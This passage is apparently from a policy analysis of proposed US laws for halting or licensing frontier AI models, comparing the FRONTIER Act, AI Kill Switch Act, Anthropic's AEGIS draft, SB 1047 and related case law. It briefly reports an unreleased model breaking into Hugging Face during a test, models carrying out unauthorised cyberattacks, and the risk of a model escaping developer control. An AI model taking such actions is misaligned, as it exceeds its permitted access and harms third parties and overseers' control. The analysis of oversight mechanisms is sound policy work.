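A developer might get around this in two ways. First, the bill preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could use that clause to attack the whole scheme, but would have more trouble using it to argue that the Secretary had misread a test result. Second, the bill makes section 8 the only route for federal halts on this ground and lets developers sue over any halt that officials impose without following it. A developer that received no written explanation for the missing notice could try to sue under that clause. The government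 would reply that the ban on reviewing provisional orders makes an exception only for constitutional claims. American courts generally presume that Congress wants agency decisions to be open to review, so the developer might win.

If Lutnick had issued the June order as a provisional order under section 8 and then withdrawn it after the same 18 days, neither Anthropic nor Legion could have brought an ordinary challenge at any stage. Section 8 also gives customers no hearing, although they may suffer as much as the developer.

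Congress would provide some check, though its committees could only embarrass a Secretary, not lift an order. The Secretary must send them each order within three days, with the reasons, and report twice a year on how the department has used the power. The public would learn less than the committees, because the duty to publish covers final orders, renewals and rescissions but not new provisional orders.

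Acting quickly probably requires a brief period without court review, but forty-five days is longer than necessary. The need for speed also doesn't justify barring review once an order has lapsed. If judges could review lapsed orders, officials would have a reason to take care with the next one.

### How a court would enforce an order

Anyone bound by an order who disobeys it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years and pay fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General could also ask the district court in Washington to compel obedience. Under the FRONTIER Act, once the Attorney General shows that someone has violated an order or is about to, the court "shall issue" an injunction or similar order. The government would not have to prove irreparable harm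 or that other remedies would be inadequate.

This rule is meant to prevent a second trial of the same question. By the time the Attorney General goes to court, the Secretary has already determined that the model threatens mass casualties. If the judge had to ask whether irreparable harm was likely, the developer could contest that determination again while it kept the model running. The government would also be in the awkward position of having to prove that a disaster was likely when its own order was supposed to prevent it.

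Congress has to state such a rule clearly if it wants judges to follow it. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board must meet the ordinary test for a preliminary injunction, because Congress had not clearly set a different one. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save an endangered fish. It reasoned that Congress had put endangered species first and left judges no room to weigh the cost. Section 8 is worded more like the law in the dam case, but is more explicit.

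The arrangement is reasonable for final orders, because the developer can challenge the order in a separate suit. It is harder to defend for provisional orders, because a judge might have to enforce one by injunction, backed by the threat of contempt, even though no judge had been allowed to examine its merits. The Supreme Court accepted something similar in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), when it upheld a wartime law that prevented defendants from contesting price regulations at their criminal trials. But that law let them contest the regulations in another court. A developer under a provisional order would have only the Secretary's own hearing and whatever constitutional claims it could make.

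In 2022, Canada's federal government proposed a simpler way to enforce such orders. Under its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a minister could have ordered whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" system to stop using or offering it if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that it created a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could then have filed a certified copy of the order with the Federal Court, making it enforceable as if the court had issued it, without having to sue first. The proposal lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended before either chamber had passed it.

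### Modified and derived models

A developer could evade an order that covered only one named model by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under a new name. The FRONTIER Act therefore extends each order, unless the Secretary provides otherwise, to any model made by altering the halted model's weights, including by compressing it or merging it with another. The order also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

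Developers use existing models to write training material for new ones, so under the provision on later models, an order against one model could halt the next generation as well. That makes sense if the dangerous ability passes to the new model, but much less sense if the fault lay in a filter that the new model does not share. The Secretary could write an exemption into the order, but would have to think of it during an emergency.

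The rules on who an order binds are narrower than the rules on which models it covers. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts with them. It would not bind a rival that had secretly trained its own model on the halted model's answers, or a stranger running a downloaded copy. The Secretary could issue a separate order against the rival only if the rival was a frontier developer. Copying a model's abilities can take much less computing power than creating them, so the rival might fall below the threshold. Section 8 works best against a company that still controls the model and is not trying to hide.

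### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It gives the power to order a slowdown or shutdown to the Department of Homeland Security instead of Commerce. The Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Its threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage is far below the FRONTIER Act's, so the water attacks would reach it much sooner.

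The bill also deals with a practical problem that section 8 does not address. A stop order is of little use if the developer cannot carry it out, perhaps because copies of the model run in several data centres or because nobody has ever practised a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, under rules due 90 days after the bill became law. Adding that duty to any halting power would be sensible. Companies could build and test the controls before an emergency, and the duty would be useful even if the government never issued an order.

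The bill's coverage is narrow, however. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies to a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and only if an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new release may have earned nothing that year, so if each model counts as a separate system, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 when the government took it offline three days after its launch. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no revenue test and applies to any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold.

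The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to third parties, and it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The Hugging Face break-in began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model. Arguably, an attack on another company stops being a test once it leaves the test environment. But the model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle to applying the bill. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by covering internal use.

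Slow reporting is another weakness, because developers would have 15 days to report an incident to the department. If the department learned of the danger only from that report, a judge could have heard both sides in the time it took officials to find out. A regulator's ability to sign an order within hours is worth much less without equally fast reporting. The FRONTIER Act does better in one respect, since it would require a licensed private assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

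A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single violation. Other breaches would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the session ended. Otherwise its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January. Democrats will control that Congress, but AP noted that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

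### Emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act draft

The newest proposal comes from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. They published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Lawmakers circulate a discussion draft to collect comments before they introduce a bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the power as "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

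That phrase emphasizes near-term danger, whereas the FRONTIER Act's definition could cover a present risk of a much later disaster. The draft also makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency power part of a much larger system of safety standards and government testing, so the Secretary could deal with a dangerous model before an emergency arose.

The emergency power would take effect long before most of the draft's other measures, which would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. Given how quickly models are improving, it makes sense to put the emergency power first. But for up to 18 months, the Secretary might have to decide whether to halt a model without the mandatory standards and resident evaluators that the draft is meant to provide. The evidence would come from much the same places as in June: the developer, its competitors and business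 partners, the intelligence agencies, and whatever testing CAISI had managed to arrange.

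## The case for requiring a judge's order

A regulator who halts a model may be relying on a competitor's tests, or on an intercepted message that nobody outside the government has seen. People who would require a judge's order want someone neutral to test such evidence before millions of people lose a product they use. They also worry that officials will use the power to punish companies the officials dislike. A judge gains nothing from the company's losses, and officials who need a court's approval must give their reasons in sworn statements before they act.

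The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the second worry is realistic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* recounts that Anthropic had refused to let the government use its model Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic argued that these measures punished it for protected speech and denied it due process, according to Lawfare. At a hearing on 24 March, Judge Rita Lin said that the measures "don't really seem to be tailored to the stated national security concern", S&P Global reported. The government's only written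 rationale was a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three actions.

If officials had needed a judge's permission, they would have had to produce that memorandum, or a better one, before acting. But Lin restrained them without any such rule. Anthropic sued on 9 March, according to the Miami Herald, and Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She put it on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported. Seventeen days is quick for a federal lawsuit, but it is about as long as the whole June shutdown, which is why some people want the judge involved at the start.

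### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

Anthropic has proposed the most detailed federal version of this idea, the AEGIS Act. On 16 October 2026 Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been showing to congressional offices. In November *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, described it as an early, private draft.

Under AEGIS, the government could seek a halt only if a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. AEGIS omits the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that the FRONTIER Act lists. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill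 has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that large-scale fraud would not count either.

The Commerce Secretary would have to approve the request in writing before the department took it to the federal district court in Washington. Only a judge could suspend the model. Business Today notes that Commerce could not shut it down alone, even after concluding that the danger was imminent. The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. It would also rule out destroying a model, much as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

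The draft is stricter than Anthropic's earlier position. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) listed court enforcement as one of several options policymakers could combine. For imminent catastrophic risks, it suggested either fast-tracked lawsuits or "provisional remedies" that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. AEGIS leaves out the second option, which would let an official act first and have a judge review the action soon afterwards.

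It is unclear how much the bar on other officials would protect companies. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has said that the court procedure would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. But the June order was itself an export control, issued by the Commerce Department. If Cimino's description is right, a Secretary who expected to lose in court could send another licence letter instead of going to a judge.

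### Encode's criticism and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, called the standard for a halt "absurdly high". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reprinted his analysis at length. Besides the casualty and damage figures, Calvin objected that the head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not have to defer to that explanation. The draft would also require the judge to consider how a halt would hurt the developer and others, but not the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is now.

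His comparison needs a qualification, because Commerce has no general right today to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. AEGIS would give it a claim, though a difficult one. By contrast, eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, and Calvin reads AEGIS as an attempt to prevent such orders.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. As a reason for the weakness, he suggested that an emergency shutdown power is among the easiest provisions for a president to use against a company the president dislikes, so someone who takes AI risk seriously might still want to limit it.

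Cimino published his reply that weekend, and Mowshowitz answered it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from California law, that they did not excuse companies from liability for smaller harms, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He agreed that the burden of proof "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed", but he wanted courts to apply a meaningful standard, as they do when the government seeks urgent orders over workplace dangers or chemicals.

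The California figures come from a law on safety plans and incident reports. A halt is a much harsher measure than a reporting duty, so using the same figures for it is not extreme. The AEGIS trigger is so hard to meet because of the word "imminent" and the need to rule out every alternative. In the water-utility example, the company could tell the judge that it was working on a filter, and the department would then have to prove that the unfinished filter was going to fail.

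Mowshowitz argued that the Hugging Face break-in would not have met the thresholds, since it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. The trigger is actually a risk of such harm, but a judge would probably still have wanted more than one break-in as proof that a disaster of that size was close. His larger objection was that some failures of frontier AI could be irreversible, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it later. He would rather have a formal mechanism that companies could quickly challenge in court than a repeat of the June order.

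### California's SB 1047

California's legislature had passed a looser court-based design two years earlier, in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer for breaking the law and ask for an injunction.

SB 1047 differed from AEGIS mainly in what the government had to prove. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or from using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. Large civil penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but an injunction did not. The attorney general could have sought one before an emergency began, even over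 a missing safety plan.

The bill also provided for evidence by requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and letting the attorney general demand their unredacted safety plans and audit reports. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and every copy of the model under its control, and had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down their customers' work in a similar way. A judge ordering a shutdown would therefore have known that the company could carry it out.

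California courts would probably have helped the attorney general somewhat. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a hazardous waste dispute, the state's Supreme Court set a rule for cases where a government seeks an injunction under a law that expressly provides for one. If the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, and the defendant has to rebut this. AEGIS comes close to reversing that presumption.

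Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) covered a letter in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, judged that the benefits of a California AI bill "likely outweigh its costs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. California's 2025 reporting law, which Anthropic endorsed according to KQED, has no power to seek a halt comparable to the one in the vetoed bill.

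### How an emergency injunction works

A government lawyer who needs an order within hours asks for a *temporary restraining order*. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may grant one without hearing the company if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the company could respond. The lawyer must also describe any attempt to notify the company or explain why notice should not be required. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. The company may ask the judge to dissolve it on two days' notice.

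For anything longer, the government needs a preliminary injunction. The leading case on the test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups had sued to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. A district judge imposed six restrictions, and the Navy challenged two. These required it to shut the sonar down when a mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce the sonar's power in certain sea conditions.

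The Court set aside both restrictions. It applied the usual four conditions: probable success, irreparable harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest. The lower courts had assumed that irreparable harm need only be possible, but the justices held that it must be likely. The Navy won mainly on the last two conditions, however. Senior officers had sworn that the restrictions would damage training against enemy submarines, and the Court held that judges must defer to military authorities' professional judgement of how important a military interest is.

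If the government sued to halt an AI model, sworn statements from senior intelligence officers would carry weight on the national interest, much as the Navy's did in *Winter*. But *Winter* also requires that harm be "likely," which could make it hard to get an order to prevent a rare disaster. If the water attacks had a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, yet a judge who reads "likely" literally could refuse the order. The government would have to argue that exposing people to such a danger is itself the injury.

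Justice Ginsburg, in her dissent, would have kept a sliding scale, under which a plaintiff who is very likely to win can obtain an injunction by showing a lower likelihood of harm. Courts have disagreed about how much of that approach survives. Morath's *A Mild Winter*, a law review article on environmental injunctions, observes that the Court endorsed the four-factor test without explaining how to apply it.

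Congress can avoid the problem by writing its own test. Federal hazardous-waste law lets the government sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Courts have read "may" and "endangerment" to mean that a serious risk is enough. An AI statute could use the same words, but it would have to replace the ordinary test explicitly, as the *Starbucks* decision showed. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico without the required water-pollution permit. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could order the Navy to apply for one without stopping the bombing.

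Cimino's comparison with workplace and chemical law therefore supports a judge's involvement better than it supports the AEGIS standard. The Environmental Protection Agency can ask a court to seize an imminently hazardous chemical or restrict its sale. Neither that law nor the workplace law requires the government to prove that every alternative would fail.

### Whether the Constitution requires a hearing first

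The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to states and cities. A company might argue that this rule entitles it to a hearing before officials take its model offline. The Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments for more than a century when the danger is urgent and a hearing is held afterward.

In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry had gone bad and demanded that the warehouse company hand them over for destruction. The company refused, and the city blocked deliveries to its warehouse. The company argued that frozen poultry could safely stay in storage while a court heard the dispute. The Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In that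 suit, the inspectors' opinion would not bind the court, and the officials would have to show that the food was unfit to eat.

In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), unlike in the poultry case, federal officials did not claim that the product, a food supplement called Nutrilite, was harmful. They found probable cause to believe that the booklet sold with it misled buyers, which allowed them to begin seizures in several places at once. The seller wanted a hearing on that finding before any seizures. The Court refused, because the seller could contest the seizures in the court cases that followed. It held that "where only property rights are concerned", it was enough for a hearing and a judicial decision to come at some stage.

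*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) is the case closest to an AI stop order. A federal law required inspectors to shut down a surface mine immediately, in whole or in part, if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Mining companies objected that inspectors might make mistakes and that operators had no chance to respond before a shutdown. The Supreme Court upheld the law because it considered the criteria specific enough to control inspectors' discretion and because operators could get a quick response. The Secretary of the Interior had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the operator could then go to court.

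So due process probably does not require a judge's approval before an emergency halt. A mistaken order against frontier AI would interrupt service to millions of customers at once, which a mistaken order against poultry would not, but the potential harm from AI is also greater. A stop order is most open to challenge over what happens after it is issued. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after finding a drug in one of his horses. The Court allowed the state to suspend him without a prior hearing but ruled against it because he had no assurance of a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the entire suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

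That decision is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which allows a wait of up to 30 days for a hearing decision and limits court review. Shortening the wait would be a much smaller change than requiring a judge's order first and would probably answer the due process objection.

### Whether halting a model restrains speech

*Ewing* was about property, but a company might argue that its model also produces speech. American law makes it far harder for officials to stop speech in advance, and such a *prior restraint* is presumptively unconstitutional. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this objection to an earlier AI licensing proposal, calling it "abjectly unconstitutional". Mowshowitz replied in *RTFB* that such warnings are useful only from people who can also tell when a bill is constitutional.

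A judge's order would not by itself answer the objection, since the classic prior restraints were court orders. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down an injunction against a newspaper, and in *New York Times v. United States* (1971) it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government had more success in 1979, when a judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Anthropic's defence in June, that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, resembles the argument that defeated that injunction.

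Supporters of a halting power can reply that an order against a dangerous capability does not target anyone's message. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials sought to close an adult bookshop for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that closing the shop did not violate the First Amendment, even though it also stopped book sales, because the prostitution had nothing to do with speech. An order stopping the San Francisco company's model from running code against other people's computers would fit this reasoning well.

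The reply is weaker when the words themselves are dangerous, as with instructions for making a pathogen. It is also weaker when an order suspends an entire general model, because that also stops millions of people from using it to read, write and argue. A court might accept that for a few days in an emergency, but officials would have a better case if they disabled only the dangerous functions. The courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech, or whose speech it would be.

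If it does count, a judge must get involved quickly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner challenged a law that required him to submit films to a state board of censors. The Supreme Court held that the censor, not the cinema, had to go to court, that any restraint before the judge's decision had to be brief, and that the decision had to come promptly. A 45-day provisional order that no judge could ordinarily review would be hard to reconcile with those conditions. AEGIS would meet them more easily, since the government would have to sue before any restraint took effect.

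Even AEGIS might face legal problems if the judge heard only the government. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), Maryland officials obtained a restraining order against a white supremacist group's rally without telling the group. The Supreme Court set the order aside because the officials had not tried to give notice. A government lawyer seeking to halt a model should therefore at least telephone the developer, which would need to be ready to carry out the order anyway.

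### One emergency handled both ways

Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a message at noon on a Friday. A criminal group plans to use the San Francisco company's model over the weekend to raise the chlorine in several cities' drinking water to dangerous levels. The company's logs show suspicious activity, but its engineers think the group is boasting.

The Commerce Secretary could make a preliminary determination and sign a stop order that afternoon. The company might disable code execution for unvetted customers by the evening. Officials would need enough evidence to convince themselves and, later, to justify the order at a hearing run by their own department.

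Under AEGIS, officials would first have to write the detailed determination and explain why neither a filter nor a warning to the utilities would be enough. The Secretary would approve it, and lawyers would file it that night with sworn statements. If the ordinary rules on restraining orders applied, a judge might read the secret message in private on Saturday and decide by Sunday. Even that quick a ruling might come too late to protect the water supply. But the judge might also learn from the company's engineers that the group's access had expired a week earlier, and refuse to order a halt.

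In an example with invented figures, each day of delay costs $100 million more than a halt would if the danger is real, and each day of a halt costs the company and its customers $20 million if it is a false alarm. The Secretary acts at once, and a mistaken order lasts the FRONTIER Act's maximum of 45 days. The judge takes two days to act, and a mistaken restraining order lasts 14. A mistaken halt therefore costs $900 million under the Secretary and $280 million under the judge, but the judge's delay costs $200 million if the danger is real. A third option is an immediate order by the Secretary that ends after seven days unless a judge upholds it.

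| Chance that officials are right | Expected loss: Secretary alone | Expected loss: judge first | Expected loss: Secretary first, judge within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $450 million | $240 million | $70 million |
| 90% | $90 million | $208 million | $14 million |

With these figures, acting through the Secretary alone is cheaper than going to the judge first only if officials are right more than about 76% of the time. That result depends heavily on how long a mistaken order lasts. If the Secretary's order also lasted 14 days, acting through the Secretary alone would be cheaper at any level of confidence, unless the judge rejected a good share of the false alarms at the outset. The figures don't include such rejections, the chance that a judge would refuse a sound request, or a monetary value for deaths.

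The procedure in the third column resembles the provisional remedy in Anthropic's June framework and is close to what Mowshowitz wants. It would still let officials extract promises and lift the order before the judge ruled, as in June. A statute could make this less tempting by letting the company and its customers claim compensation for lost days, since a judge would then have to decide whether the order was lawful even after it was lifted.

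## The case for approval before release

Stop orders from regulators and injunctions from judges come only after somebody has noticed a danger. Supporters of approval before release think this will often be too late, so they want the developer to show that a model is safe before anyone outside the company can use it.

Some harms happen too fast for a government to respond. If a model helps someone make and release a pathogen, an order to halt the model the next morning won't help the people already infected. Nor can an order recover weights that are already public, so the government's last real chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model is before its release. Even a hosted model is easiest to halt before release, when nobody outside the company relies on it, and gets harder to halt as hospitals and power companies start to depend on it.

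A drawback of requiring approval before release is that officials know least about a model then. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control early on, when its effects are hardest to foresee, and that by the time the effects are clear, people have organised their lives around it.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose government testers try the San Francisco company's model before release and get it to break into a simulated water-control system in three attempts out of 100. The company's engineers reply that real systems are better protected. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk to stop the release, and three successes in a simulation might not be enough, so the model could go on sale. Under a licensing law, the company would have to show that the model met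 the standard, and the same three successes might be enough for its application to be rejected.

Licensing also gives a company good reason to answer officials' questions quickly, because it earns nothing from a new model until the licence is granted. When officials are arguing over whether to issue a stop order, the model keeps running and the company keeps earning. The regulator has less reason to hurry over a licence, since the public will blame it for a disaster it approved but will hardly notice a useful product that arrived late.

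Some invented figures show how much the length of a review matters. Suppose it takes 60 days and each day of waiting costs the company and its future customers $20 million, or $1.2 billion per model. If one model in 100 is dangerous and reviewers catch half the dangerous ones, they prevent one dangerous release in every 200 reviews. Review is then worth the cost only if such a release would do more than $240 billion of damage that a later stop order could not prevent. With a 10-day review, the figure falls to $40 billion. Both are far above the $1 billion in the usual US trigger. Reviewing every frontier model therefore makes sense mainly for people who fear disasters on the scale of a pandemic, who think dangerous models will be much more common than one in 100, or who expect most of the review to happen while the company prepares its launch.

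### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system and could block dangerous models, while independent verification organisations would carry out the examinations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and argued that only legislation could require every company to have them.

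Hashim and colleagues do not discuss the standard a model would have to meet or how long the regulator would have to decide. Both will matter more than whether the scheme is called "licensing". The standard could be absolute, barring any model capable of certain attacks, or it could compare the model with what attackers can already get. Fable 5 might have failed an absolute test but, on Anthropic's account, would have passed a comparative one. The comparative test seems fairer to each applicant, but it would let risk rise gradually if each model were only slightly more dangerous than the last.

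Congress could leave the definition to the regulator, though that can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

A licensing law also has to specify what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962.

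The Institute for Security and Technology found that a 2026 framework for frontier AI kept the older default of allowing release if the regulator did not finish in time. CAISI would have had to evaluate each model before release but could not have blocked one. Making developers wait for a decision has a drawback too, because an overworked agency can keep products off the market by falling behind. The Environmental Protection Agency has often missed its 90-day deadline for new chemicals since 2016, when Congress required it to reach a decision on each one before manufacture could begin. For a frontier model, barring release until the regulator approves it still seems the better default, provided that the deadline is short and the company can ask a court to make the regulator decide.

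### Testing before internal use

Hashim and colleagues report that under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

A check before internal use is attractive because a rule on release alone would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face break-in. But the earlier check might not have prevented the break-in either, since the attack began during a test, and evaluators have to run a model to test it. The draft would need to come with strict rules on how companies isolate a model under test.

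Internal use also matters because developers use their newest models to build the next ones. The draft would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and keep specified levels of human oversight. These powers go well beyond licensing a product, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

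Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved in the same direction on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reported that he proposed requiring risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and giving government the authority to block models judged unsafe. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. These proposals sound much stronger than his company's AEGIS draft, but they were still too weak for Representative Greg Casar, who wants Congress to ban superintelligent AI.

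An older bill shows that a law can require testing without requiring approval. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The threshold for an advanced system is 10^26 operations of training computation, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

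Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the department would give the developer a formal report on a model's risks, but the developer could release the model whatever the report contained. As the bill is worded, a company that had joined the programme and answered every request would not even have to wait for the report. The bill's ban also covers only systems that leave the developer's custody, though this includes open-weight release, where advance testing is most valuable.

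The bill's purpose is to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing first and choosing a standard afterwards was sensible in September 2025. It is harder to defend now that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, because the recommendations would not arrive until about 2028 if the bill were enacted in early 2027.

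### Voluntary review and the White House Accord

The federal arrangements in place are voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed mandatory licensing and, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Officials were close to a final framework for those reviews by late July, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that it was still unclear how a review would work, which models counted as frontier models, and whether companies could really decline.

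On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, which AP described as largely a set of voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. The companies met officials on 3 December to agree dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to outside systems. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

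Those dates could improve safety inside the companies, but none of them requires a company to wait for the auditor's opinion before releasing a model. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported that Trump has called the agreement "morally binding", which implies that no court can enforce it. At a technology summit on 8 October, Schiff argued that voluntary safeguards were not enough because there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem". A company that holds back a model for more tests may lose customers to one that does not. Even so, Amodei has announced that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. An approval rule would spread the burden of such delays across every competitor under American jurisdiction.

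| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the model | What has to wait | Can the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Licensed private assessors | Release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Internal use and release | Yes |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | Department of Energy | Release, until the developer takes part in testing | No, if the developer takes part |
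| Executive order of 2 June | In force | Federal reviewers, if the company agrees | Nothing | No formal power |
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | Nothing | No |

### Approval without a statute

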